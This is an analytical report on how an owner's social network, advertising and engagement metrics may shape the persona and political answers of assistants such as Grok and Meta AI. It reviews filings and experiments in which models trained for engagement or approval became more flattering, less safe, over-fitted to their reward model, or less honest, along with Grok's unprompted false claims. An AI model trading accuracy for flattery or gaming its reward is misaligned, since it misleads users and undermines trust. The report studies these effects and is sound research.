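# How Distribution Through a Social Platform Shapes an AI Assistant's Behavioral Targets

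## Assistants inside social networks and the ways their behavior is set

A platform assistant is an AI assistant that people reach mainly through a social network owned by the same company. The best-studied example is Grok, which answers questions on X (formerly Twitter). Meta AI is built into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and My AI is built into Snapchat. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are standalone assistants, because most people reach them through a dedicated app or website.

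Social networks earn their money from attention and subscriptions, and they closely track time spent, replies, likes, return visits and renewals. These measurements may change an assistant's behavioral target, which is what its developer tries to make it do. Developers set this target through training rewards, guidelines for the people who grade answers, written instructions that the model reads before each conversation, and tests that a version must pass before release. A model may not behave as its developer intended, so an outsider who sees only its answers has to infer the target from them. The possible influence of these measurements matters most for an assistant's persona (its character, tone and manner toward the user) and its political answers, because the developer has the most room to choose there.

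### The assistants and their owners

Meta and Snap both announced plans for generative AI products within three months of ChatGPT's release. Prakash (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg wants A.I. 'personas' for your Facebook and Instagram accounts*, reported that Meta's chief executive was setting up a generative AI product group, with the long-term aim of putting "personas" in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. At about the same time, Snap announced that it would add a chatbot for paying users, running on an OpenAI model. Meta launched Meta AI in September 2023.

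xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded in 2023, developed Grok. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) dates the first model, Grok-1, to November 2023. At first, users talked to Grok in a chat window on X. From early March 2025, they could also summon it publicly by writing "@grok" in a post. In August 2025, xAI opened Grok 4 to everyone on X, with tighter limits for non-paying users.

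X's ownership changed twice. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for a planned sale of shares, dates xAI's purchase of X's parent company to March 28, 2025, and SpaceX's purchase of xAI to February 2, 2026. SpaceX accounts for both as deals "between entities under common control", meaning that Musk controlled the companies before and after. It also warns investors in the filing that Musk will be able to decide any matter that needs shareholder approval, including who sits on the board. The AI unit was renamed SpaceXAI, and on October 4, 2026 Musk posted that it would become SpaceXSI, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). Research on Grok mostly still uses the older name, xAI.

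### The points of control

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. A company that owns a social network has a supply of text that its competitors lack. On its help page for Grok, X reserves the right to share with xAI users' public posts, their profiles, their exchanges with Grok, and metadata "such as engagement and reposts". X's listed purposes include making answers more "accurate, relevant, and engaging", improving Grok's sense of humor, and keeping it "politically unbiased". Users can opt out. The terms don't show which data xAI used for which model, or whether it used the engagement counts to filter roughly for quality, to teach the model what people react to, or not at all.

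Developers next fine-tune the model on human judgments. Raters, whom xAI calls AI tutors, write example answers or grade the model's own, and further training makes the model's answers more like those the raters approved. The raters' guidelines therefore determine much of the assistant's target behavior. Users do some of this grading too. X may train on a conversation that a user has marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, even if that user has opted out of training in general.

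In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Developers can score a mathematics answer by checking the result, but for charm or tact they have to choose a judge and tell it what to look for. In *Grok 4.1* (2025), the announcement of a new model version, xAI reports that it applied reinforcement learning to "style, personality, helpfulness, and alignment", with other AI models as the judges. The announcement omits the criteria those judges received, which would explain much about Grok's persona.

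To choose among candidate versions, many consumer companies run A/B tests, giving two versions to random groups of users and comparing what the groups do. From November 1 to 14, 2025, xAI sent a growing share of its live traffic to early builds of Grok 4.1 and ran blind comparisons of paired answers, in which the new model won 64.78% of the time. These comparisons measure which of two answers people prefer, and they can favor a different model than a test that measures how many users return the following week. xAI also reports one figure for grok.com, X and the mobile apps combined, so readers cannot tell whether people on X had different preferences from people elsewhere.

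The quickest way to change a deployed model's behavior is to edit its system prompt, the instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation. This requires no training, and a company can write a different prompt for each surface where users meet the model, such as a public thread, a private chat app, or the API through which outside developers call it. Developers who use the API usually get the model without the consumer app's instructions. In its consumer FAQ, xAI (2025) says users of the standalone Grok app can pick a persona, such as a "fun" one or an "unhinged" one that may be offensive. The company's general description of Grok there, an entertaining companion with wit and humor, is close to the one on X's help page, so the advertised persona, at least, hardly varies with the surface.

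The last point of control is retrieval, in which a model looks up material while composing an answer. Grok can search both public X posts and the web, and it relies heavily on the posts. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real chatbot conversations, counts 40,624 references to X in Grok's answers and 12,507 to Wikipedia, the next most common source. Perplexity, a search-based assistant from an unrelated company, drew on more varied and encyclopedic sources. Distribution could therefore shape political answers even without an engagement metric. If the posts Grok finds favor one side of a dispute, its answer may too, even if nobody at the company intended it.

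A platform has more of these controls if it builds its own model. xAI and Meta do, and they have all of them. Snap launched its assistant on OpenAI's model, so it could write the assistant's instructions and choose where it appeared, but OpenAI had already done the pretraining.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders get to read the system prompt more often than anything else that sets an assistant's behavior, because companies sometimes publish it. They almost never publish reward functions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 developers on 100 disclosure items, found similarly uneven disclosure. xAI and Meta each earned three of the four points for model behavior policy, which covers permitted behaviors, desired response characteristics, the system prompt and the model's visible reasoning. On the twelve items about how a company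 acquires training data, including data from its own products and the instructions it gives to paid workers, Meta earned four points and xAI none.

Even the better of these scores is weaker evidence of disclosure than it seems. A company earns the system-prompt point by disclosing the prompt for one distribution channel, so it can publish the instructions for a chat app and withhold those for a public thread. The index also covers training objectives, but a clear general description is enough, even if it leaves out much about the actual reward. xAI scored 14 out of 100 overall, tied with Midjourney for last. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary from Stanford HAI, the university institute behind the index, says xAI shares no information about the data behind its models. That is slightly too strong, since xAI's FAQ describes pretraining on filtered web pages, but readers can't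 tell from the FAQ how much of Grok's training came from X.

OpenAI, whose assistant is standalone, earned one of the twelve data points and three of the four behavior points, almost the same as xAI. This kind of secrecy is therefore not a sign of social-network influence.

### Public threads and private chats

In a private chat, only the person who asks reads the answer. A public thread on X has at least three parties: the user who tags Grok, the person whose post is under discussion, and anyone else reading. *Asking Grok* (2026) calls this a structurally different form of deployment. Typically, a user who doubts a post writes "@grok is this true?" beneath it, and Grok replies within seconds. *Fact-check?* (2026) points out that some users make such requests insincerely, to mock the poster.

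In the 41,735 English-language interactions that Mei and colleagues collected between August and November 2025, more than nine in ten calls to Grok were replies to an existing post. Besides looking for information, people used Grok to settle or win disputes, and some requests for its opinion had a performative quality, like a host turning to an expert guest on a news program. Such exchanges complicate the idea of a satisfied user, because an answer that pleases the person asking may embarrass the person who wrote the post. If the two then argue for an hour, their argument adds to the reply count just as thanks would.

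Most of Grok's public replies are read by hardly more people than a private answer would be. Half had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours, while the posts that opened the conversations had a median of 39,304. A developer might still write the assistant's instructions with the rare widely shared reply in mind, because that reply brings praise or trouble.

X also offers a private route. A button on each post opens a chat window with Grok, so the same network contains both surfaces.

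### Two rival explanations

An assistant on a social network may be flirtatious, combative or politically slanted because the owner wants it that way, rather than because of the network's metrics. A June 2025 AFP report on SpaceDaily describes how Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa to people who had not asked about it, which xAI blamed on an "unauthorized modification". Musk had earlier spread the unfounded claim that South African leaders were calling for such a genocide. When an AI expert asked Grok who might have changed its prompt, it named Musk as the most likely culprit, but its guess is not evidence, because a chatbot has no special knowledge of who edits its instructions. Still, it is hard to think of an engagement metric that would have justified this change. Musk does not own Meta or Snap, so a trait that Grok shares with their assistants is harder to attribute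 to his tastes.

The other rival explanation is commercial pressure that every assistant faces, since developers of standalone assistants also need subscribers and return visits. xAI promoted Grok 4.1 by citing its first place on LMArena, a public site where people vote between answers from unnamed models, and its score on a test of emotional intelligence. Developers without a social network can pursue those rankings too. A warmer Grok is therefore weak evidence that X shaped its behavior, unless standalone assistants did not become warmer over the same period.

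### Comparisons that can isolate distribution

Researchers can try to separate these causes by putting the same questions to the same model on different surfaces. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, had professional fact-checkers rate 100 posts that users had asked about on X. The Grok bot agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through the API agreed with the fact-checkers more often, at a rate not significantly different from the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. Something about the deployment on X may have reduced accuracy, such as the instructions, the retrieved posts, or perhaps a different version of the model. But this method can only detect what a company adds for a particular surface. If data from X had shaped the model during training, the API version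 would carry the same influence, and the comparison would not reveal it.

Researchers can instead compare different models on the same platform. Like Grok, Perplexity's bot answered in public threads on X. Renault and colleagues found that the two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated, and that in 13.6% of cases one called a claim true and the other called it false. The public setting alone cannot explain this gap, since both bots worked in it. But the companies differ in nearly everything else, including their owners, training data and search tools, so the gap is not evidence that X's metrics influenced the answers either.

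The remaining method compares one assistant before and after a change. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports climate scientist Andrew Dessler's observation that Grok's third version promoted fringe views on climate that earlier versions had not, while ChatGPT and Gemini continued to give the consensus position. The comparison with these standalone assistants makes an industry-wide shift unlikely. It does not show whether the owner's wishes or the network's metrics caused the change, and a new model version changes many things at once. An edit to the system prompt is a cleaner test, provided someone records the date, because the underlying model can stay the same.

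The mergers are poor dividing lines for a before-and-after study. Musk already controlled both companies before the purchase of X in March 2025, and Grok had been on X for more than a year, so the purchase started neither the shared ownership nor the distribution. The public "@grok" replies did put the assistant in a new part of the platform, but they arrived in the same month as the merger, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

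## What platforms earn from an assistant, and how those metrics could reach training

However, the mergers brought the finances of X and Grok into public view, because SpaceX had to describe both businesses to investors before it sold shares to the public in June 2026. Its June 1 filing shows how the company earns money from them and how it hopes to earn more. The figures show which kinds of behavior would earn money, though not what xAI trains Grok to do.

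### Users and revenue

About 550 million people used X or Grok in the month to March 31, 2026, up from 520 million at the end of 2025. SpaceX counts anyone with a registered account who opened either service at least once in 30 days, and it tries to count people who use both only once. About 117 million of them used Grok's AI features, up from 89 million. Both figures include people who only use the Grok app, so they do not show what share of X's users use Grok. Social Media Today, a trade publication, put that share at about 21% because it took the 550 million to be X's users alone. SpaceX does not break down Grok's users by where they use it, so outsiders cannot tell from the filing how many use Grok on X, or how much X's own metrics would matter to Grok's developers.

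SpaceX's AI segment consists of X, Grok and the company's data centers. In 2025 the segment had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion, and it spent $5.1 billion on research and development. Advertising on X brought in $1.844 billion, or 58% of the revenue. The other $1.357 billion came from "AI Solutions & Infrastructure", which combines subscriptions to X and Grok, sales of X's data, and fees from developers who use the Grok API.

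Subscription revenue grew by $365 million in 2025, though some press accounts have reported that figure as the year's total. In its discussion of the year's results, SpaceX attributes the $465 million growth in "AI Solutions & Infrastructure" mainly to this increase and an $88 million increase in data licensing. The company does not publish total subscription revenue, but its other figures imply a range. Subscription revenue grew by $157 million in 2024, so the 2025 total was at least $522 million. Data licensing grew by $90 million in 2024, so it accounted for at least $178 million of the category in 2025, leaving at most $1,179 million for subscriptions. Even at the top of that range, subscriptions earned much less than advertising.

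The balance is changing, however. In the first quarter of 2026, subscription revenue was $177 million higher than a year earlier, while advertising revenue was $100 million lower. SpaceX blames the fall on a rebuild of its advertising system that briefly disrupted sales. Paid subscribers rose from 4.9 million to 6.3 million during the quarter. Of those 6.3 million, about 4.4 million paid for an X plan and 1.9 million for a Grok plan. Grok plans accounted for about 1 million of the increase, but the March figure includes a basic tier, SuperGrok Lite, that the December figure does not.

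Osmonbekov (2026) calculated in the Fortune article *Top analyst* that 1.6% of Grok's monthly users pay for a Grok plan, compared with roughly 5% of ChatGPT's users in 2025. This probably understates the share who pay for Grok, because X's paid plans also include better access to it. If every X subscriber used Grok, the share would be about 5.4%, so the true figure is somewhere between the two. The share matters for the assistant's incentives because a company with few paying users has more to gain from the attention of users who don't pay.

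SpaceX as a whole depends on that attention much less than Meta does. X's advertising made up about 10% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, whereas Meta gets nearly all of its revenue from advertising. SpaceX can cover losses at X with profits from Starlink, its satellite internet service, and it also rents out its data centers. Social Media Today reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, will pay $15 billion a year for access to them, more than four times what SpaceX's entire AI segment earned in 2025. With this much other income, SpaceX can absorb the losses if Grok annoys advertisers or bores users. That leaves more room for Musk's own preferences to shape Grok, so Meta is the better case for studying the advertising incentive on its own.

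### Plans to earn more from X and Grok

SpaceX tells investors that it will raise X's revenue by "increasing engagement across our users", persuading more of them to subscribe, and earning more advertising revenue from each user. It plans to build Grok further into X to help people find and analyze posts and get support. SpaceX says Grok already increases engagement on X by improving the systems that interpret and recommend posts.

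This is the filing's most direct link between Grok and an engagement metric, but it concerns how posts are selected for a user's feed. Better recommendations could keep people on X for longer without any change in how Grok talks. If the same model both ranks posts and answers questions, training it to rank posts might affect its answers, but SpaceX does not say whether this happens.

SpaceX mainly plans to sell more subscriptions to the separate Grok app by adding features and releasing more capable models. It adds that there "might be" an opportunity to put advertising in the app. Social Media Today found a hint of this in SpaceX's statement that it does not currently sell advertising on the Grok API, but the passage about the app is more explicit. Advertising in the app would give SpaceX some of the same incentives there as it has for Grok on X.

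X charges many advertisers only when someone does what the advertiser is paying for, such as clicking on an ad, and it sets most prices by auction. A long argument beneath one of Grok's replies gives X more chances to show ads, but it may earn little if the people arguing ignore the ads or if advertisers avoid the topic. A product team that tracks time spent on X or the number of replies is therefore using a rough substitute for revenue.

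X's count of daily posts is an especially poor guide to whether Grok is doing a good job. SpaceX reports about 350 million posts a day, a figure it defines to include Grok's interactions with users and posts from AI-managed accounts. Every answer Grok gives raises the count, whether or not anyone finds it useful. Social Media Today notes that X reported 500 million posts a day in 2023 and that the makeup of the new figure is unclear, so the two may not be comparable.

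SpaceX says that access to posts on X gives Grok current information and "diverse viewpoints", and that Grok can therefore provide the most objective answers. The claim about current information is plausible, because a model without search cannot know what happened an hour ago, and people often post about events before news sites cover them. The claim about objectivity needs more support, because people who post on X are not a representative sample of the public, and many posts repeating one mistaken report can look like independent confirmation.

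SpaceX's main evidence for Grok's ability is the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions that does not test whether posts from X improve answers. A direct test would compare the same model's answers to the same questions with and without X search. The closest comparison is Renault and colleagues' study of the Grok bot and the API versions, in which the bot did worse, though X's posts are only one possible reason.

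Grok also needs X as a source of training data. SpaceX warns investors that fewer users or lower-quality posts on X could hold back Grok's development. SpaceX would therefore want X to stay busy even if X earned nothing from advertising.

### What the data terms allow

X's terms cover personalization as well as training, and personalization can affect an assistant's behavior without retraining. X may send xAI a user's profile, posts, interests and past exchanges with Grok so that Grok's later answers are "more relevant and engaging" to that person. If Grok adapts to each user, its persona and political answers could differ from one person to the next. X does not say whether it treats political interests differently from other interests. Users can turn personalization off with a separate setting from the one for training.

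The training opt-out has another exception besides thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. X says that when people use a feature powered by Grok, such as recommendations, Grok will learn from their behavior there even if they have opted out. X does not explain what "learn" means. The behavior might change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or the system might only keep a record of what each person liked. If the weights change, engagement would directly affect the model, and opting out would not prevent it.

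For the separate Grok app, xAI's May 2025 FAQ also lists engaging answers among the aims of training on users' conversations, so this aim is not limited to Grok on X. xAI lets people use their X data to personalize the app. It promises not to sell users' data or share it with third parties for advertising. It is unclear whether X counts as a third party, since the FAQ describes X as a separate company but xAI had bought X's parent company about six weeks earlier. Either way, the promise covers sharing with others and would not stop a company from using chats to choose which ads it shows.

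In October 2025, Meta announced that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalize the posts and ads they see on its apps. Someone who had chatted about hiking, for example, might start to see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about sensitive subjects, including health, religion and political views, to target ads. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

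Under this policy, Meta can earn money from a chat that contains no ads, because what the user reveals makes ads elsewhere more valuable. This gives Meta a reason to want a persona that people like to confide in. Meta has less to gain from political conversations, since it has ruled out using them for ad targeting. The advertising incentive should therefore affect Meta AI's persona more than its political answers.

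### An objective with two parts

A simple formula shows what happens when a developer values engagement alongside the quality of answers. Suppose the developer scores each possible version of an assistant as

R = aQ + bE

where Q is answer quality, including accuracy and usefulness, and E is engagement. E could stand for minutes of use, replies, return visits, or "user active seconds", a metric that xAI has reportedly tracked. The weights a and b express how much the developer cares about each. If b is above zero, the assistant learns to seek engagement for its own sake.

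This may do no harm at first. People tend to return to an assistant that answers well, so a poor assistant can often improve quality and engagement together. But engagement also has sources that have little to do with quality, such as flattery, provocation, or a question at the end of every answer to keep the conversation going. If F is the engagement from these sources, then in the simplest case E = Q + F, and the developer's objective becomes R = (a + b)Q + bF.

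Eventually the two compete. An answer that flatters the user has to leave out an unwelcome correction, and an answer written to provoke has to leave out the qualification that would calm everyone down. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the best achievable versions all satisfy Q² + F² = 1, so that more of one means less of the other. The version with the highest score then has

Q = (a + b) / √((a + b)² + b²)

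With a = 1 and b = 0, quality is at its maximum of 1. With b = 1 it falls to 0.89, and as b grows large it approaches 0.71. An assistant that started at Q = 0.3 would improve even under the strongest engagement reward, while one that started at Q = 0.9 would get worse. A developer could therefore add an engagement reward to a weak model, see quality rise, and wrongly conclude that the reward will always be safe. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

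Some engagement metrics are easier to use as rewards than others. A developer can link a thumbs-up or a follow-up message to the answer just before it, and can train a reward model to predict such reactions. The developer will find it far harder to tell which of last month's 60 answers caused a subscriber to renew. Developers are therefore more likely to train directly on quick reactions, and to use renewals and return visits when choosing between finished versions of the assistant.

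### How A/B tests can select for engagement

The assistant's target can include engagement even if b = 0 throughout training. Suppose a company trains four versions only for answer quality. They will still differ somewhat in tone, length and willingness to argue, partly by chance. If the company then runs an A/B test and releases the version that people use most, it has selected for engagement.

The size of the effect depends on how much the versions differ. If their engagement scores follow a normal distribution, the most engaging of four versions will on average score about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the most engaging of ten about 1.54. The effect on quality depends on how quality correlates with engagement across the versions. Choosing the most engaging of four lowers expected quality by about 0.31 standard deviations if the correlation is −0.3, and raises it by the same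 amount if the correlation is +0.3.

A shift of 0.31 standard deviations may be too small for anyone to notice in a single release, but such shifts can accumulate if the company builds each new generation on the last winner. The same can happen with system prompts, which are easier to vary than models. A company could test a dozen sets of instructions in a month and keep the one that brought the most people back, which could make the assistant more flattering without anyone having decided that it should be.

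A company can guard against this by refusing to release any version whose quality has fallen below a set level, but this works only for the kinds of quality it measures. The company can easily check answers to math problems before every release, but it is much harder to test whether an account of an immigration dispute is fair or whether a lonely user would be better off closing the app.

xAI's live trial of Grok 4.1 would have allowed this kind of selection. But xAI published only the blind preference result, which leaves open whether it also selected for engagement.

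### Why measured tasks crowd out unmeasured ones

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled a similar problem in the workplace in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In the simplest case, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but cannot observe the worker's effort directly. The employer can measure the results of one task, with some error, and pay a bonus for them, but has no measure of the other. If both tasks draw on the same time and attention, a larger bonus makes the worker do more of the measured task and less of the unmeasured one. In their best-known example, teachers paid according to test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

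The best bonus for the employer to offer is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same value for the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much doing more of one task adds to the burden of the other. The denominator accounts for risk through r, the worker's dislike of uncertain pay, and σ², the measurement error.

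The main lesson, from the numerator, is that when two tasks compete for a worker's effort, the best bonus falls as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable. Assume there is no risk and C₁₂ is half of C₂₂. If the tasks are equally valuable (B₁ = B₂ = 1), the best bonus is 0.5, half of what it would be if the measured task were the only one. If the unmeasured task is twice as valuable as the measured one, the best bonus is zero, and the employer should pay a fixed salary and rely on the worker's willingness to do both tasks reasonably well.

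At an AI company, the worker is like a product team, and the measured task is like increasing engagement. A team whose promotions depend on return visits will spend more time on notifications and personas and less on checking whether political answers are fair. The comparison fits the model itself less closely, since a language model does not get tired or worry about its income. But an answer has limited space and a training run has a limited budget, so improving one behavior can still limit improvement in another.

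A company that applies Holmström and Milgrom's result will keep its engagement bonuses small. Their model predicts crowding out if managers underestimate the damage or if the damage mostly falls on other people, so it does not imply that every social network will ruin its assistant. The second condition is quite likely to hold in public threads. If Grok wrongly labels someone's post as false, it harms the poster and readers who believe the label, but X may lose little money as a result.

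### A worked example

Advertising can change which version of an assistant a company prefers, even if users behave exactly the same way. In an example with invented numbers, a company tests a plain version of its assistant against a chattier one. The chattier version raises average use from 100 to 120 minutes a month, and each minute earns $0.01 in advertising. But some of the 5% of users who pay $8 a month find the chatter tiresome, so the renewal rate among paying users falls from 90% to 87%.

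| Monthly figures per user | Plain version | Chattier version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | $1.000 | $1.200 | +$0.200 |
| Subscription revenue after renewals | $0.360 | $0.348 | −$0.012 |
| Total with advertising | $1.360 | $1.548 | +$0.188 |
| Total without advertising | $0.360 | $0.348 | −$0.012 |

The company with advertising releases the chattier version, while the company without it keeps the plain one. Neither has to prefer chatty or plain assistants to make its choice, and the first company would release the chattier version even though its most committed customers dislike it.

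The outcome depends on the period measured. Subscribers who leave don't return, so the loss grows after the first month. Suppose 0.5% of users newly subscribe each month, which would hold the paying share at 5% with the plain version. With 87% renewal, the paying share eventually settles at about 3.8%, and the company's monthly loss rises from $0.012 per user to about $0.09. Advertising at one cent a minute still more than covers this loss.

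But one cent a minute is a high estimate. X's 2025 advertising revenue comes to about $3.50 for the year per monthly user of X and Grok, or $0.30 a month. At 100 minutes a month, that is $0.003 a minute, so the extra 20 minutes would earn $0.06. The chattier version would then win a one-month test but lose money in the long run.

The result reverses again if fewer people pay. On March 31, 2026, about 1.1% of the combined users of X and Grok had a subscription of any kind. At that rate, the long-run loss is about $0.02 per user, and the chattier version earns more overall, even with the lower advertising revenue. The example leaves out the cost of running the model. If users spend the extra 20 minutes chatting with the assistant, the company has to pay for the computing, whereas scrolling through an argument that one short reply started costs it almost nothing.

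### Why subscriptions and caution could favor better answers

Subscriptions can give a company the opposite incentive. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee brings in no more money by chatting for longer, and the company has to pay for the computing power behind each additional answer. The ideal subscriber therefore gets a good answer quickly and renews. Kyle Poyar, a former investor whom Osmonbekov interviewed, said people will probably never pay for Grok unless they use it at least weekly for something valuable. Keith Snyder, an equity analyst, attributed Grok's low share of paying users partly to competitors' better models. If Poyar and Snyder are right, SpaceX would gain more by making Grok more capable than by making it more entertaining.

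The recent growth in Grok subscriptions gives this argument some support. Engagement still matters, though, because Poyar's advice also requires frequent use. A standalone company that depends on subscriptions will watch weekly return visits closely and may reward whatever raises them. Subscriptions reward usefulness only to the extent that subscribers are paying for it, and they could also pay for a companion persona that becomes a daily habit without being especially accurate.

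Advertisers can also push a platform toward caution. X's advertising revenue fell by $595 million in 2024, which SpaceX attributes to the loss of advertising partners. Social Media Today compares the $1.8 billion that X earned from advertising in 2025 with Twitter's total revenue of $4.4 billion in 2022, about 90% of which came from advertising. On those figures, X's advertising revenue has fallen by more than half since 2022. Few engagement gains could make up for a loss that large. But most of the decline came before Grok began replying in public threads in March 2025, so it is evidence of how advertisers treat a platform they dislike, with little bearing on how they react to a chatbot.

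SpaceX warns investors that Grok's "Unhinged" voice mode and "Spicy" image mode could provoke a similar backlash from users or advertisers, and it lists sycophancy among the problems that expose the company to legal risk. The Irish Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in February 2026 into how Grok on X uses Europeans' personal data. The US Federal Trade Commission has asked xAI and other companies how they test the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. Apple and Google could also remove the apps from their stores.

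The company kept both modes despite warning about them, so it evidently thought they were worth the risk, or Musk wanted them anyway. The inquiries SpaceX describes mostly concern sexual images, children and personal data. A slightly flattering answer about tax policy is unlikely to attract a regulator's attention, and an advertiser may never see it. Outside pressure is therefore more likely to prevent scandals than to stop a gradual change in tone.

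### What each explanation predicts

If the network's metrics influence the assistant, its persona should change after tests that measure use, in ways that hold people's attention. Instructions written for a public thread or an app with advertising should encourage more interaction than those for the API, while any influence through training would appear everywhere the assistant is available. Meta AI should show the effect at least as strongly as Grok, since Meta depends more on advertising, and Grok's own app should become more like the version on X if SpaceX introduces advertising there. Engagement alone favors answers that start arguments in public or agree with the user in private, so any resulting political slant should vary with the audience rather than consistently favor one party.

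If subscriptions and caution matter more, Grok should become more accurate and less theatrical as subscription revenue catches up with advertising revenue. Versions that subscribers dislike should fail their release tests even if free users spend more time with them. Political answers should become more careful after public failures and stay that way.

If Musk's preferences explain Grok's political slant, its answers should lean toward his views whoever is asking, even when this drives away advertisers or subscribers. Changes to Grok should follow his public complaints about it more closely than they follow test results. Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI should not lean the same way.

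If the commercial pressure that all developers face made the platform assistants warmer and more flattering, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini should have changed in the same way, by about as much and at about the same time. A model's age and how its developer trained it should then predict its persona better than whether its owner also runs a social network.

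## Experiments that train or select models for engagement

A network's metrics can explain an assistant's persona or politics only if a model's behavior changes when its developer rewards attention or approval. Researchers have tested this since 2023. Companies with chat products have run experiments on real users but have mostly measured how much engagement rose. Academic researchers have looked more closely for harm, but they have used language models in place of real users.

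### Choosing replies that keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to make these bots more engaging without retraining them. Their chatbot used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on novels. They trained a second, smaller model on logs of the app's conversations to predict how a user would react to a reply. The labels came from what users did next, so nobody had to grade replies by hand. The chatbot then wrote several replies to each message, usually four, and the app showed only the one that the second model scored highest.

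In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this selection lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%, compared with the same chatbot without the scoring model.

The results depended on which user reaction the scoring model predicted. In one 30-day test, predicting whether the user would continue the conversation made conversations 23.6% longer and raised retention by 12.1%. Predicting whether the user would keep the reply rather than press a button for a different one made conversations only 3.6% longer but raised retention by 24.7%. Predicting both raised retention by 30.3%. People usually ask for a new reply because the first was bad, so at least some of the gain in retention probably came from better answers.

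Irvine and colleagues did not measure flattery, accuracy or dependence on the app. Because their users came for entertainment, the experiment is more informative about persona than about how an assistant handles facts or politics.

### Meta's experiments on its own users

Meta has published two papers on training models for engagement or approval and testing them on people who use its apps. These papers confirm that Meta has trained models this way, which outside experiments cannot do.

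*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emojis that people give to the Meta AI chatbot's messages, called Love Reactions, as a training signal. The researchers chose this signal partly because it predicted retention. When a new user's share of Love Reactions on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8% higher. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart, then used it to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's language model.

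The training combined three rewards, much like the objective R = aQ + bE. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 throughout, while the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The version with a heart weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version with no heart reward, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. Helpfulness, as scored by a separate model, fell by about 4% and 16% respectively. Safety scores fell too, partly because users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right.

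Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase is a rise from about 1 per 1,000 messages to 1.28. The change in persona was easier to see. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model also learned to say goodbye, because people often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant chat. In the version with the highest weight, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and some conversations had a goodbye at every turn.

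Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without the heart reward. A developer trying to maximize minutes of use would want more of them. Training for approval and training for time spent can therefore change a persona in opposite ways, so "trained for engagement" is too vague to predict how an assistant will behave.

The other paper, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. These characters are separate from Meta AI, and their model is built on Llama 3.1. The researchers write that their models are "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". Paid annotators judged which of two replies was more engaging, and a reward model trained on those judgments guided most of the training. Two smaller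 models predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs up, and the team used these predictions to choose training examples.

Meta tested each of the last eight versions on real users for a week. It measured how regularly people used the characters ("breadth") and how much active users used them ("depth"). Seven of the eight increased both, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. At least one measure of quality also improved, as the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% over the project.

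The twelfth version was the exception, as depth of use fell by 2.9%. The reward model had preferred its replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, well above the usual 50–65%. The team concluded that it had trained too hard against an imperfect reward model, and then treated any preference rate above 65% as a warning. This rule protects engagement from errors in the reward model's estimate of it, but does not protect users whom the model keeps talking by flattery. The main response metrics that Nie and colleagues list include length, emoji, positive tone, preachiness and needless refusals, but not flattery or dependence.

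Neither paper tests political answers. Han and colleagues describe a live trial, not a permanent release, so their results do not show that everyone who uses Meta AI now talks to a model trained on heart reactions. The experiments at Meta and Chai show at most that an engagement reward would have been feasible for Grok. One of Nie's co-authors has since moved to xAI and may have brought some of the expertise with him, but that is not evidence of how xAI trains Grok.

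### Writing posts for a simulated audience

Grok's public replies are read by an audience as well as by the person who asked, and none of the experiments above included an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over an audience when selling products, campaigning for election, and posting on social media. They argue that models become less honest and less safe as they succeed in competition.

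In the social media task, a model read a news article from CNN or the Daily Mail and wrote two posts about it. Its instructions were to get as many likes as possible while staying faithful to the facts. Twenty simulated users, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, read both posts and each chose the one they would like. Each simulated user had a short biography. The two that El and Zou print describe film characters, one of them Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

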